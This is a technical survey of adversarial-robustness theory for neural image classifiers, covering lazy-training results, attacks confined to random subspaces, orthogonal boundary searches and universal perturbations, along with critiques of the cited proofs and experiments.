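A network with purely random weights classifies nothing useful. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extended the result to trained networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Their network has one hidden layer of N neurons and the score

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{s=1}^N a_s\max(w_s\cdot x,\,0),$$

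where the signs a_s = ±1 are random and fixed, and the weight vectors w_s start with independent standard normal entries. The network is in the lazy regime if every w_s ends up within C₀/√N of its starting value, for some constant C₀. Theorists study this regime because they can prove that gradient descent succeeds in it.

With N = 100,000, C₀ = 10 and d = 784, a weight vector of length 28 may move by only about 0.03. Many such small movements together can still produce an accurate classifier. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, lazy networks told handwritten 0s from 1s with a test error below 1%.

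For inputs of length 1, they proved that a single gradient step with length of order 1/√d changes the label. At any fixed input, this holds with high probability for all lazy networks that share the same starting weights. No training method, including adversarial training, can therefore help if the weights stay this close to their starting values. As a corollary, they showed that with high probability every such network has an error rate of at least 90% under attack.

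The proof compares the trained network with its random initialization. The weight changes can shift the score by at most C₀, since each of the N neurons contributes at most (C₀/√N)/√N = C₀/N. Only on the order of √N neurons can have a different on/off state at x than they had at initialization. The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least √d/4, and it changes by only a small fraction of that length within a distance of order 1/√d.

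The theorem requires the width N to be at least d^2.4 and at most C₄·exp(d^0.24), where C₄ is an unspecified constant. For d = 784, the lower limit is about 8.8 million neurons and the upper limit is 141·C₄. If C₄ were 1, d would have to be at least about 3 million for any width to satisfy both conditions.

The experiments suggest that the effect sets in much earlier. With N = 1,000, the accuracy of adversarially trained lazy networks under attack collapsed at a budget of around 5/√d. However, the lazy premise was essential. For d = 784 and a budget of 0.2, networks whose weights could move slightly more than 25/√N from their start became completely robust to the projected gradient descent attack. A stronger attack might still have succeeded, but the theorem does not guarantee this for networks whose weights move further.

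### The two corollaries for subspaces

Dohmatob and colleagues combine these results with Theorem 5. Their Corollary 1 concerns networks with M layers, including the output layer, whose inner weights are random. The output weights may be random or trained, and training only these weights is known as the random features regime. The corollary assumes that the inputs have length √d and that the alignment of V does not shrink as d grows. The average fooling rate is then at least a constant multiple of P(m_f(X) ≤ ε | X ∈ C′), minus δ. If the output weights are also random, a constant budget guarantees a fooling rate of at least a constant multiple of 1 − δ. Corollary 2 makes a similar statement about lazy networks with one hidden layer.

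Corollary 1 is purely asymptotic. It requires the smallest width, counting the input dimension, to be at least of order (ln d_max)^(40M), where d_max is the largest width. For M = 2 and d_max = 10,000, this bound is about 10⁷⁷. If the input dimension and the width are equal, both must be at least about 10²¹⁶, ignoring constants. Even this condition is too weak for the proof, because the paper's radius R = √d_min/(ln d_max)^(80M) is less than 1 at the smallest permitted width. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes an exponent of 240 per hidden layer, which raises 10⁷⁷ to about 10²³¹. No network that anyone could build satisfies either condition, although the 15% estimate above suggests that the gradient is fairly stable at ordinary sizes.

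The extension to trained output weights also has a gap. The lemmas it relies on assume random output weights, but Corollary 1 takes β to be on the order of the output weight vector's length for any choice of weights. If training puts nearly all of the output weight on neurons that are inactive at x, the gradient at x is much shorter than the output weight vector. Penalizing large output weights discourages such solutions, but the paper doesn't prove that it rules them out.

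Both corollaries also set γ to zero, as if the lemmas held at all inputs simultaneously, but the lemmas cover only one fixed input at a time. This is easy to fix for a fooling rate because it is an average over inputs. If the lemmas fail with probability τ at each input, the expected share of inputs where they fail is at most τ, and γ can account for it.

A more serious problem with Corollary 2 is its definition of the lazy regime, which allows each weight vector to move by about 1/√N of its length. In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, the starting vectors have length √d, and the fraction they can move is √d times smaller. The looser definition admits robust networks. For example, suppose the network is rescaled so that the weight vectors start with length about 1 and the inputs have length √d. Moving every w_s by a_s·u/√N, where u is a unit vector, adds about u·x/2 to the score. For two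 classes centred at √d·u and −√d·u, the scores are near ±√d/2, or ±14 for d = 784, while the gradient has length below 1. A perturbation of constant length cannot fool this network when d is large, so the corollary needs the stricter definition.

Even then, its budget range needs a correction because it leaves out the alignment. The paper states that the average fooling rate is at least 1 − δ for any budget between c₅ and c₁, where c₅ is an upper limit on the margin and c₁ is the radius R. But Theorem 5 requires the margin to be at most (α − θ/β)ε, so the range has to start at c₅/(α − θ/β), which is 2.5·c₅ when α = 0.5 and θ/β = 0.1. For a fixed α, the corrected range is not empty if d is large enough, because the lemma on gradient changes holds for any constant radius and makes θ/β as small as necessary.

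### Subspaces with few dimensions

A random subspace has constant alignment only if its dimension k grows in proportion to d. The random subspaces of dimension √d from the linear case do not qualify, because their alignment falls to zero as d grows.

A well-chosen subspace can be much smaller than a random one. In a very wide random network with one hidden layer, the gradient at x is proportional to the sum of a_s·w_s over the active neurons, about half of the total. The sum over all neurons therefore has an alignment of about 0.71 with the gradient at almost every input. This single vector is as useful as a random subspace with half the input dimensions.

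For d = 784 and inputs of length 28, a step of length 2 along this vector typically changes the gradient by 21% of its length. The two bounds then give a fooling rate of roughly 68% to 93% for the line, compared with 84% if the score were linear.

Theorem 5 is less informative about small random subspaces. An alignment of α requires a budget of about 1/α, so a smaller α means a longer step, which switches more neurons. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, the typical change in the gradient stays below α only if k is greater than about 63 for d = 784, or about 2,100 for d = 150,528. For smaller k, the effective alignment is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee.

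This limit comes from the proof, which compares the change in the whole gradient with the part of the gradient that lies in V. A different argument, not in these papers, avoids it. If x is fixed and V is drawn without looking at the weights, the network restricted to the (k + 1)-dimensional space spanned by x and V is also a random ReLU network, with k + 1 input dimensions. This is because projecting a vector of independent normal weights onto a fixed subspace gives another such vector. The theorem for unrestricted attackers then applies to this smaller network and gives a successful perturbation of length of order ‖x‖/√k.

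That perturbation may have a component along x, which the attacker in V cannot use. But without bias terms, multiplying an input by a positive number never changes its label. Rescaling the perturbed input removes the component along x and lengthens the rest of the perturbation by at most a modest factor when k is much smaller than d. For inputs of length √d, a budget of order √(d/k) is therefore enough, as it is for a linear classifier.

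The argument also works for lazy networks, since projecting a weight vector cannot increase how far it has moved. In both cases, k + 1 replaces d in the conditions on the widths. For random networks, k then only has to exceed a power of the logarithm of the largest width, but the exponent is as enormous as before.

### Networks trained to the end

Dohmatob and colleagues say they cannot extend their theorems to fully trained networks. When they compare such networks with the theory, they set θ = 0 and R = ∞ rather than estimating either value. This treats the networks as linear.

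They also leave open the case of several classes. For random weights, the guarantee extends easily to this case because the difference between two class scores is itself the score of a random network, and an attacker can change the label by reversing the comparison between the top class and any rival. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so the probability of failure rises by a factor of at most 45.

Fully training the network may not remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir that gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, favours non-robust networks.

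Part of a fully trained network can stay random. Suppose that all training inputs lie in a subspace P, for example because certain border pixels are black in every training image. Gradient descent changes the first layer's weight vectors only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the part of each weight vector orthogonal to P keeps its random starting value, however long training lasts. This part has no effect on training, because it contributes nothing to the score of an input in P. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi analysed networks with one hidden layer in this setting in 2023.

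Let V be a k-dimensional subspace orthogonal to P. Suppose the first-layer weights start with variance 1/d, the output weights are ±1/√N, and about half of the neurons are active at x. Then the gradient projected onto V has length about √(k/(2d)). If the attacker controls 49 permanently black pixels out of 784, this length is 0.18. The linear estimate of the required budget is then 5.7 if the trained score at x is 1. If training has raised the score to 10, the estimate is 57, about twice the length of an input of length √d.

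The network's designer can also remove the weakness. Smaller starting weights shorten the projected gradient in proportion. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, brings the untrained parts of the weights towards zero because nothing in the data builds them up again. Adversarial training can also change these parts if the attacked images leave P. Natural images usually lie near a subspace rather than exactly in it, so ordinary training also changes the weights slightly in the remaining directions, which makes the calculation approximate.

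## Trained image networks attacked in random subspaces

No useful lower bound on attack success covers an ordinary, fully trained image network, because nobody can bound how much its gradient changes along an attacker's path. Researchers can still attack such networks inside random subspaces and check whether the results follow the formula for linear classifiers. For a linear classifier whose weight is spread over many coordinates, success depends on the budget ε, the subspace dimension k and the input dimension d only through ε√(k/d) if the budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and only through εk/d if it limits the largest change to any one coordinate.

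### Curves that coincide after rescaling

Godfrey and colleagues ran the most extensive test of this prediction. They attacked a small convolutional network for MNIST (98.95% validation accuracy), a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 (91.72%) and a ResNet50 for ImageNet (72.84%). The two ResNets are residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input.

In most experiments, the attacker controlled k randomly chosen coordinates. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Godfrey and colleagues attacked the whole validation set at 32 budgets and 32 values of k. On ImageNet, they used 10,000 images, eight budgets and eight values of k. They tested subspaces drawn uniformly from all directions only on MNIST, with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm.

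The success curves for different k had the same shape but covered different budget ranges. Multiplying each budget by k/d when it limited the largest single change, or by √(k/d) when it limited Euclidean length, made the curves nearly coincide on all three networks. The researchers judged the match from plots and did not quantify the remaining differences. Uniformly random subspaces gave similar results on MNIST.

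On the ImageNet network, success dropped significantly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the coordinates. That threshold depends on the budgets used in the experiment. When the change to each coordinate is limited, an attacker with 10% of the coordinates does about as well as an unrestricted attacker with a tenth of the budget, so success drops only slightly if a tenth of the budget is already more than enough, and not otherwise.

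An attack with a smaller budget weakens after losing far fewer directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) reports unrestricted attacks on an MNIST network, with budgets given as a share of the image's Euclidean length. A budget of 15% lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points, and one of 10% lowered it by only 28. If the √(k/d) rule holds for that network, removing 56% of the directions from an attack with a 15% budget would have the same effect as cutting its budget to 10%, so the accuracy loss would shrink from 82 points to 28.

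The curves would agree at both ends even if the rule were wrong. At a budget of zero, they all start at the network's error rate on clean images, because Godfrey and colleagues count those errors as successes. This rate is about 1% on MNIST, 8% on CIFAR-10 and 27% on ImageNet. At very large budgets the curves approach 100%, so only the part in between tests the rule. Counting these errors as successes also inflates the ImageNet results. A plotted success rate of 50% means that the attack fooled the network on about 31% of the images it had classified correctly.

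The rescaled curves match for Euclidean budgets, so the gradients of these networks are probably spread over many coordinates. If the gradient at each image lay along a single coordinate, the curves would separate.

Godfrey and colleagues suggest using the rule to estimate the success of an attacker with partial access by measuring unrestricted attacks on a model and rescaling the result. For an attacker who controls 50 of 500 input dimensions under a Euclidean limit, the estimate is the unrestricted result at about a third of that limit. The method breaks down when the rescaled change no longer fits into the pixel range. For example, if an unrestricted attacker has to change every pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range, an attacker with 0.1% of the coordinates would have to change each of them by almost four times the whole range.

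Godfrey and colleagues also compared the curves with predictions from other theories. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues for the unit cube has no dimension term, so if it governed attacks in subspaces, success would depend on ε alone. The measurements don't fit that prediction, but they don't call this a contradiction, because the theorem rests on a chain of inequalities and was meant to show that adversarial examples exist, not how their number scales.

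### Attacks that fall short of their budget

All of these curves come from one attack, projected gradient descent with 16 steps, and poor tuning can distort them. Godfrey and colleagues found that with some standard step sizes, the perturbation stayed well below the permitted length ε. For example, 16 steps of length ε/16 reach the limit only if they all point the same way. If their directions are unrelated, the perturbation is only about ε/4 long.

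To choose a better step size, they treated the steps as a random walk, an assumption they call almost certainly false, and doubled the result to be safe. With a Euclidean limit, each step has length ε/2 for every k. With a limit on each coordinate, the step must shrink as k grows, because the largest of many random sums grows with their number. The step size falls from about a third of the limit for 15 coordinates to about a ninth for all 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet photograph.

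The curves still coincide if the shortfall is the same fraction of the budget at every k, because they all shift equally. But if that fraction varies with k, the shortfall could separate curves that should coincide or hide a real difference between them.

Even a long gradient attack can miss most of the perturbations that would succeed. On the network of Johnson and Rim, 20 runs of 1,000 steps succeeded on 9.79% of images at a budget of 10% of the image's length. AutoAttack, a standard package of several attacks, succeeded on 28.01% at the same budget and 11.08% at three quarters of that budget. True fooling rates are therefore probably higher than those in the 16-step curves. Gradient attacks are also more likely to find perturbations that the linear formula predicts than those that depend on curvature, which may make the networks look more linear than they are.

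Pixel limits cause another problem when the subspace V is not spanned by coordinates. An attacker can only brighten a black pixel, but a random direction darkens about half of the black pixels. Clipping these forbidden changes moves the perturbation out of V, so Godfrey and colleagues then project it back onto V. For small k, this leaves about half of its length on an all-black image, and the projected image can again contain pixels darker than black. Because MNIST images are mostly black, the results for uniformly random subspaces are less precise than those for coordinate subspaces, where clipping keeps the perturbation within V.

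Paiton and colleagues found a related error in two earlier studies that clipped supposedly orthogonal perturbations to the pixel range. When they repeated the procedures on 100 MNIST images, no pair of vectors was still orthogonal after clipping. One of the studies was *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, so its counts of orthogonal attack directions are unreliable.

With a limit on the total change (p = 1), measured success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell at the largest budgets. This was the clearest sign that the attack was failing, because the true fooling rate cannot fall as the budget grows. Godfrey and colleagues also tried the step that is optimal for a linear score. It changes only the most useful coordinate, so 16 steps can alter at most 16 coordinates, and it failed on ImageNet.

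On MNIST, the p = 1 curves for larger values of k nearly coincided without rescaling. The estimate based on normally distributed weights worked fairly well for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for somewhat larger ones. Because the attack was so unreliable, these results are weak evidence about whether the linear prediction holds for p = 1.

### Lower bounds beside measured success

Dohmatob and colleagues plotted their lower bound next to the measured success of projected gradient descent in random subspaces. Two of their networks took 784-dimensional Gaussian data as input and had one hidden layer of 100 neurons. One had purely random weights, and the other had random inner weights and trained output weights. The third network was a LeNet trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 8 in MNIST. The paper gives the size of this two-digit dataset as 20,000 examples, although MNIST contains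 fewer than 14,000 images of 0 and 8. The researchers later added an adversarially trained LeNet and a ResNet for CIFAR-10.

Measured success rates were above the bound in every case, but the paper is inconsistent about how far above. In the introduction, Dohmatob and colleagues describe the bounds as close to the actual fooling rates. In the appendix, they say the bounds may be too conservative, which they attribute to using only first-order information.

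That can't be the whole explanation, because the bound for random subspaces guarantees only about half the true rate even in the Gaussian example with a linear classifier, d = 784 and k = 28. The network with random weights has almost the same distribution of margins as that classifier, so if the plotted bound uses the same estimate of alignment, a similar gap would appear for the network even without curvature.

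The plotted curves aren't proven minimums for these networks because they treat the gradient as constant (θ = 0 and R = ∞). Dohmatob and colleagues write that these values work for their experiments, but success rates above the curves don't confirm the values. The curves are better read as linear predictions with a safety margin.

### Other shapes that follow the same rule

Godfrey and colleagues take the match with the linear formula as support for the theory that adversarial examples arise because networks are locally linear. The match does support that theory, but some very nonlinear classifiers also follow the formula. In the slab with the score f(x) = 1 − x₁², for example, results for random subspaces follow √(k/d) closely when k is not too small, even though the gradient reverses direction in the middle of the slab. The formula requires a boundary that is flat over the distance the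 attacker travels, but not the small θ or small curvature constant that the theorems assume.

The rescaling rule does not hold for every boundary shape. In the Gaussian example with a ball as the target and d = 784, rescaling the unrestricted result predicts a fooling rate of 99.5% for a random 28-dimensional subspace with a budget of 10.6, but the true rate never exceeds 53%. Rescaled curves that stay close together up to high success rates are therefore evidence against boundaries that curve away strongly in most directions. Measurements by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard are consistent with this, as the perturbation lengths they found in random subspaces were within about 10% of the linear prediction on average.

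Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a different geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, samples from this set varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. They argue that small perturbations succeed because such a large set comes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those that were more accurate under attack had lower-dimensional sets, down to about 250 dimensions for the most robust.

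This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the measured dimension partly depends on the distance it is meant to explain. Salvatore and colleagues sampled a set by starting from random noise images and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. If the set is close to every noise image, the samples hardly move and still look like noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions, so the short distance itself makes the measured dimension high.

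Their explanation also fits the √(k/d) rule, since a large region with a smooth boundary looks flat from nearby. Experiments in random subspaces can't easily distinguish the two explanations. Attacks in deliberately chosen directions reveal more about how a network differs from a linear classifier.

### Removing seven directions from an attack

Johnson and Rim looked for a small subspace that contains much of an adversarial perturbation. Write σ(z) for the output of a ReLU layer that receives the vector z. For a given image, they take the difference σ(z) − z at each such layer and carry it back to the input through the transposed weight matrices, ignoring the earlier ReLUs:

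$$\psi_\ell=W_1^{\top}W_2^{\top}\cdots W_\ell^{\top}\,\big(\sigma(z_\ell)-z_\ell\big).$$

They made this choice because, at a given z, the ReLU has the same effect as the matrix I − uuᵀ, where u is a unit vector along σ(z) − z. If these vectors stay fixed, the network becomes a fixed affine map plus a correction that responds only to changes in the span of the directions ψ_ℓ. Their MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers and an accuracy of 99.48%. Its pooling layers kept the largest of several neighbouring values. After they rewrote these as ReLU layers, the network had seven such directions for each image.

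They then removed these seven directions from the perturbations that AutoAttack had found at a budget of 10% of the image's length, or about 0.92. The attack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing a random seven-dimensional subspace reduced it only to 25.42%, the median of five trials.

The success rate can drop by two thirds even if much less than two thirds of each perturbation lay in the subspace, because many successful perturbations end just beyond the boundary and a slight weakening undoes them. If the network were linear near each image, removing a share s of the perturbation's squared length would have the same effect as reducing the budget by that share. AutoAttack's success falls to 9.20% at a budget of about 7%, which suggests that s is about 30%. For a random subspace, s averages 7/784, or 0.9%, and the same method gives a success rate of 27.1%. The measured rate is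 lower, at 25.42%, so 30% is probably somewhat too high. Still, the seven directions contain far more of the perturbation than a random subspace would.

Johnson and Rim did not let the attacker search again after removing the directions. By the linear estimate, an attacker who avoids all seven from the start would keep an alignment of about 0.84 and succeed on about 15% of images. Removing the gradient itself would be a more demanding comparison. For a two-class linear classifier, removing that one direction makes every perturbation fail.

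They also attacked the network directly by moving each image forward or backward along one of the seven directions at a time. They report a success rate of 7.79%, compared with 1.88% for random vectors. The steps were up to three times as long as the AutoAttack budget and could push pixel values outside the valid range. The 7.79% is exactly the sum of the success rates for six step lengths, which is correct only if no image was counted at more than one length. Otherwise, the true rate could be as low as 3.03%.

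Because the seven directions change from image to image, the result doesn't conflict with the √(k/d) rule, which concerns subspaces chosen without looking at the network. The experiments cover only MNIST, and Johnson and Rim make no claim about larger images.

### Fifty orthogonal routes to the boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured how quickly the distance to the decision boundary grows as an attacker uses up the best directions. They tested a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70, each in an ordinary version and one adversarially trained with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for successive orthogonal perturbations, each as short as possible, keeping pixel values within range without clipping.

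The search found 50 directions for each of the 100 images. The distance to the boundary grew with each successive direction, fastest over the first few. For the ResNet-50, the table gives the share of images whose first and tenth perturbations fit within a given budget. The paper multiplies these results by each network's accuracy on clean images, and the table removes that factor.

| Euclidean budget | Ordinary training, 1st | Ordinary training, 10th | Adversarial training, 1st | Adversarial training, 10th |
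|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

With ordinary training, the first perturbation is typically about 0.1 long, and the tenth is rarely longer than 0.25. By the √(d/k) rule, an attack along a single random direction would have to move about 55 times the shortest distance.

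For a linear classifier with ten classes, a search that found the true minimum each time would stop after nine directions, because those directions would span all nine differences between the weight vector of the image's class and those of the other classes. No perturbation orthogonal to all nine differences can change the label. An imperfect search can find more directions because the first nine may not fully span the differences. But search errors alone are unlikely to explain 50 directions on every image, particularly as Paiton and colleagues measured much stronger curvature within these subspaces than within random ones. The same network can thus look almost linear in a random subspace but clearly nonlinear in one whose directions the attacker selects.

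They also sampled 100 random combinations of the directions for each image and found that the boundary usually stayed close to the image in directions between the axes. This result is less certain because they counted only directions that met the boundary before leaving the pixel range, which excluded up to 60% of the samples for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded directions probably have the most distant boundaries.

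Adversarial training mainly increased the distances to the boundary. At a budget of 1, the adversarially trained network resembles the ordinary one at a budget of 0.1. The pattern differs at 0.5, the budget used in training, where the share of fooled images falls from 28% for the first direction to 7% for the second and then hardly changes. For many of the images fooled at that budget, the search found only one direction that reached the boundary within it. The longer perturbations were noticeable from about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

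If adversarial training moved every boundary ten times as far away without changing its flatness, then under the √(k/d) rule, attacks in random subspaces would also need ten times the budget. Dohmatob and colleagues found only a slight drop in success on their adversarially trained LeNet. That network's task was much easier than CIFAR-10, and the effect of adversarial training depends on the budget used, so the two results can both be right.

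The pixel range matters more on MNIST, where most pixels are at one end of it. Paiton and colleagues' search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the MNIST images. In six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinary network, about 90% of the sampled directions left the pixel range before reaching the boundary. A linear formula that ignores the pixel range will overstate the success of attacks on such images, especially when a small k requires large changes.

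## One direction for every input: universal perturbations

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed universal perturbations, which are the same for every image, for six ImageNet networks. These vectors changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Depending on the network, a single vector changed the predicted labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 images not used to compute it.

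The algorithm works through a set of training images, 10,000 in the main experiment. Whenever the current vector fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the shortest extra step that moves the image across the decision boundary, then projects the sum back to within the size limit. With a Euclidean limit of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, the vectors changed the labels of 82% to 90% of images across six networks. On CaffeNet, one of the six, a random vector of the same length changed only 10% of labels.

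### What stays the same for every input

Theorems about universal perturbations differ in what they fix across inputs. The gradient theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues fixes a subspace, so even when k = 1 the attacker can choose the sign and length of the step for each input. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves one theorem for flat boundaries, where only the sign can vary, and one for curved boundaries, where the whole vector is fixed. The proofs about compact regions in the 2022 preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues also fix the whole vector.

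The sign matters most with two classes, because a fixed vector can fool a linear classifier on only one of them, which is half of the inputs if the classes are equally common. Within that class, a vector that moves one input across the boundary also moves every input with a smaller margin across it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a version of this for random data, where a successful attack on one input also works with high probability on others of its class.

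With many classes, the limit of one half no longer applies. A long enough vector can push nearly all inputs of a linear classifier into a single class. If there are 1,000 equally common classes, this changes 99.9% of the labels. The perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for GoogLeNet similarly sent most images to a few labels. Success rates well above 50% on ImageNet are therefore no evidence by themselves that the boundaries are curved.

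The defender also benefits when the attacker must use one vector for all inputs. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) trains networks so that their robustness to this weaker attacker can be certified.

### The spectrum of the gradient directions

If the gradients at many inputs share a few directions, those directions should make a good subspace for an attack. Theorem 1 of Dohmatob and colleagues makes this precise with the matrix

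$$\Sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(X)\,\eta(X)^{\top}\;\big|\;X\in C'\big],$$

where η(X) is again the gradient scaled to length 1. For any unit vector u, the number uᵀΣu is the mean squared alignment of the line through u. The eigenvalues of Σ are nonnegative and add up to 1. If all gradients lie on one line, the first eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0. If the gradients point equally often in every direction, each eigenvalue is 1/d.

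Let s be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, and let V be the span of their eigenvectors. For every α below √s, the theorem states that V is (α, δ)-viable with

$$\delta=\frac{1-s}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. The mean squared alignment of V over the positive inputs is the trace of Π_VΣ, which equals s. Let P be the share of positive inputs whose alignment is at least α. The squared alignment is at most 1 for these inputs and at most α² for the rest, so

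$$s\;\le\;P+(1-P)\,\alpha^2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P\;\ge\;\frac{s-\alpha^2}{1-\alpha^2}=1-\frac{1-s}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

Suppose d = 784 and the five largest eigenvalues add up to 0.9. With α = 0.5, δ is 0.1/0.75, or 13.3%, so the five-dimensional subspace has an alignment of at least 0.5 for about 87% of the positive inputs. A random subspace would need 196 dimensions for a typical alignment of 0.5. If 95% of the inputs have a margin of at most 1, and the score is linear over the distance the attacker travels, then a budget of 2 gives a fooling rate of at least about 82%.

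The theorem is conservative because it uses only the mean of the squared alignment. No choice of α brings δ below 1 − s. If s = 0.5, half of the gradients could lie in V while the other half are orthogonal to it, and the bound must cover that case. In the very wide random network discussed earlier, a single vector has an alignment of about 0.71 at almost every input, so the largest eigenvalue is about 0.5. For α = 0.6, the theorem allows up to 78% of the inputs to have an alignment below 0.6, although almost none do.

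### Why the mean gradient matters

Dohmatob and colleagues call Σ the covariance matrix of the gradient directions, but their proof relies on the uncentred matrix defined above. A covariance matrix is computed after subtracting the mean. For a linear classifier, every gradient direction equals w, so the centred matrix is zero and has no meaningful top eigenvector, even though the line through w is the best possible subspace. The guarantee still holds with the centred eigenvalues and eigenvectors, because subtracting the mean can only lower the measured squared alignment, but those eigenvectors may miss the most useful direction.

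That direction is also the one that a fixed vector needs. The same proof gives a version for fixed vectors, which is not in the paper. Let μ be the length of the mean of η(X) over the positive inputs, and let u be the unit vector along this mean. The signed alignment η(X)·u has mean μ and never exceeds 1. For every α below μ, it is therefore at least α for all but a share

$$\frac{1-\mu}{1-\alpha}$$

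of the positive inputs. On these inputs, the fixed vector −εu lowers the score from the start. The earlier lower bounds for smooth scores and for nearly constant gradients then apply to this one vector, with the signed alignment in place of the usual one. If μ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the share of exceptions is 20%.

In the slab with the score 1 − x₁², half the gradients point one way along the first axis and half point the other way, so the largest eigenvalue is 1 but μ is 0. This is why, in the earlier comparison, a fixed vector did only half as well as an attacker who can choose the sign.

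### Testing the top eigenvector

For the first three networks from their random-subspace experiments, Dohmatob and colleagues computed the gradient directions at 1,000 inputs and used the top eigenvector of the matrix of these directions as a universal perturbation on separate test inputs. For each network, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the success rate rose quickly with the budget and stayed above the predicted minimum. The predictions are again derived by treating the gradient as constant, so this agreement does not confirm that it is.

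The appendix gives both a centred and an uncentred formula for the matrix, so it is unclear which one produced the plots. For the network with random weights, the uncentred matrix should have one dominant eigenvalue, because its dominant direction is close to the mean gradient, which centring would remove.

The paper presents the theorem as a justification for two earlier methods, but the link to one of them is loose. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) used gradients of a hidden layer's outputs rather than gradients of the score. They stacked the layer's Jacobian matrices for 64 images into a matrix J and looked for the vector v that makes ‖Jv‖_q largest under a limit on each pixel, usually with q = 10. If the layer were the score itself, and the objective and the limit both used Euclidean norms, v would be the top eigenvector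 of an uncentred gradient matrix in which longer gradients count for more.

With the same limit of 10 out of 255, their best vectors changed the labels of 60% of images for VGG-19, 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50. On VGG-19, they reached 56% with 16 images, whereas the 2016 algorithm reached only about 20% with 128. Layers near the input gave better vectors than layers near the output. A larger effect on the hidden layer did not reliably mean more changed labels. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value more than five times that of another but gave a slightly lower success rate.

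### Flat boundaries with shared normals

The other method that Dohmatob and colleagues set out to explain comes from the 2016 paper, in which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest perturbation r(x) for many images. Each r(x) is perpendicular to the boundary where it meets it, so these vectors give the boundary's orientation near each image. For CaffeNet, they lay mostly in a small subspace. A random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors changed the labels of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space.

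The flat-boundary theorem of 2017 turns this observation into a guarantee. For simplicity, it assumes that every input is at distance 1 from the boundary, so all lengths are multiples of that distance. It also assumes that a k-dimensional subspace S contains most of every normal, with ‖Π_S r(x)‖ ≥ 1 − ξ for almost every input, and that the boundary is flat enough out to the distance

$$\rho=\frac{\sqrt{e\,k}}{\delta\,(1-\xi)} .$$

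There is then a vector v of length ρ such that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, adding or subtracting v changes the label.

In the proof, v is a random point on the sphere of radius ρ in S. For each input, with probability at least 1 − δ, the component of v along the normal is long enough to reach the boundary. On average, a random v therefore moves at least a share 1 − δ of inputs to the boundary, so some particular v must move at least that share.

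With k = 100, ξ = 0 and δ = 0.1, the required length is 165 times the distance to the boundary. By the rough figures in the 2016 paper, that distance is about 52 for a typical ImageNet image, so a perturbation of length 2,000 is about 39 times as long. At that length, the fooling rate guaranteed by the theorem is at most 58%, even if all normals lie in the 100-dimensional subspace and the sign can be chosen for each image. The vector from the 2016 algorithm changed 86% of CaffeNet's labels at the same length with a fixed sign.

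Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the flat model could not fully explain the weakness of deep networks. But this gap alone does not rule out flat boundaries, since the theorem's bound is loose even when the boundaries are perfectly flat. For a linear classifier with two classes, the theorem requires a step of 16.5 times the distance to the boundary to reach 90%, while a step of one distance along the normal reaches 100%. A random vector from S is also much less effective than the best one.

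### Boundaries that curve around the input

The second theorem of the 2017 paper concerns boundaries that bend towards the input. Here the sign of the curvature matters, whereas the curvature in *Robustness of classifiers* counts bending in either direction. For almost every input x, and for all but a share β of the directions v in a k-dimensional subspace S, the theorem considers the plane through x that contains r(x) and v. It assumes that the boundary in this plane curves around x with strength at least κ, out to the distance

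$$\rho=\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{k}}+\frac1{\sqrt\kappa}.$$

Some fixed vector of length at most ρ then changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of inputs. Lengths are again measured in multiples of the distance to the boundary.

In the proof, the assumption is that, within each such plane, the region around x lies inside a disc of radius 1/(2κ) that touches the boundary at x + r(x). (The printed condition has its inequality reversed, so that labels would change inside the disc.) A step from x at right angles to r(x) leaves the disc after √(1/κ − 1), which explains the second term in ρ. The first term allows for vectors that point partly away from the nearest boundary. The sign of v hardly matters, because a line through a point inside the disc leaves it in both directions.

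Strong shared curvature makes a much shorter vector sufficient. If the disc has a radius of 5 distances (κ = 0.1), with k = 50 and δ = 0.1, a vector of 6.6 distances is enough, compared with 117 under the flat theorem for the same k and δ.

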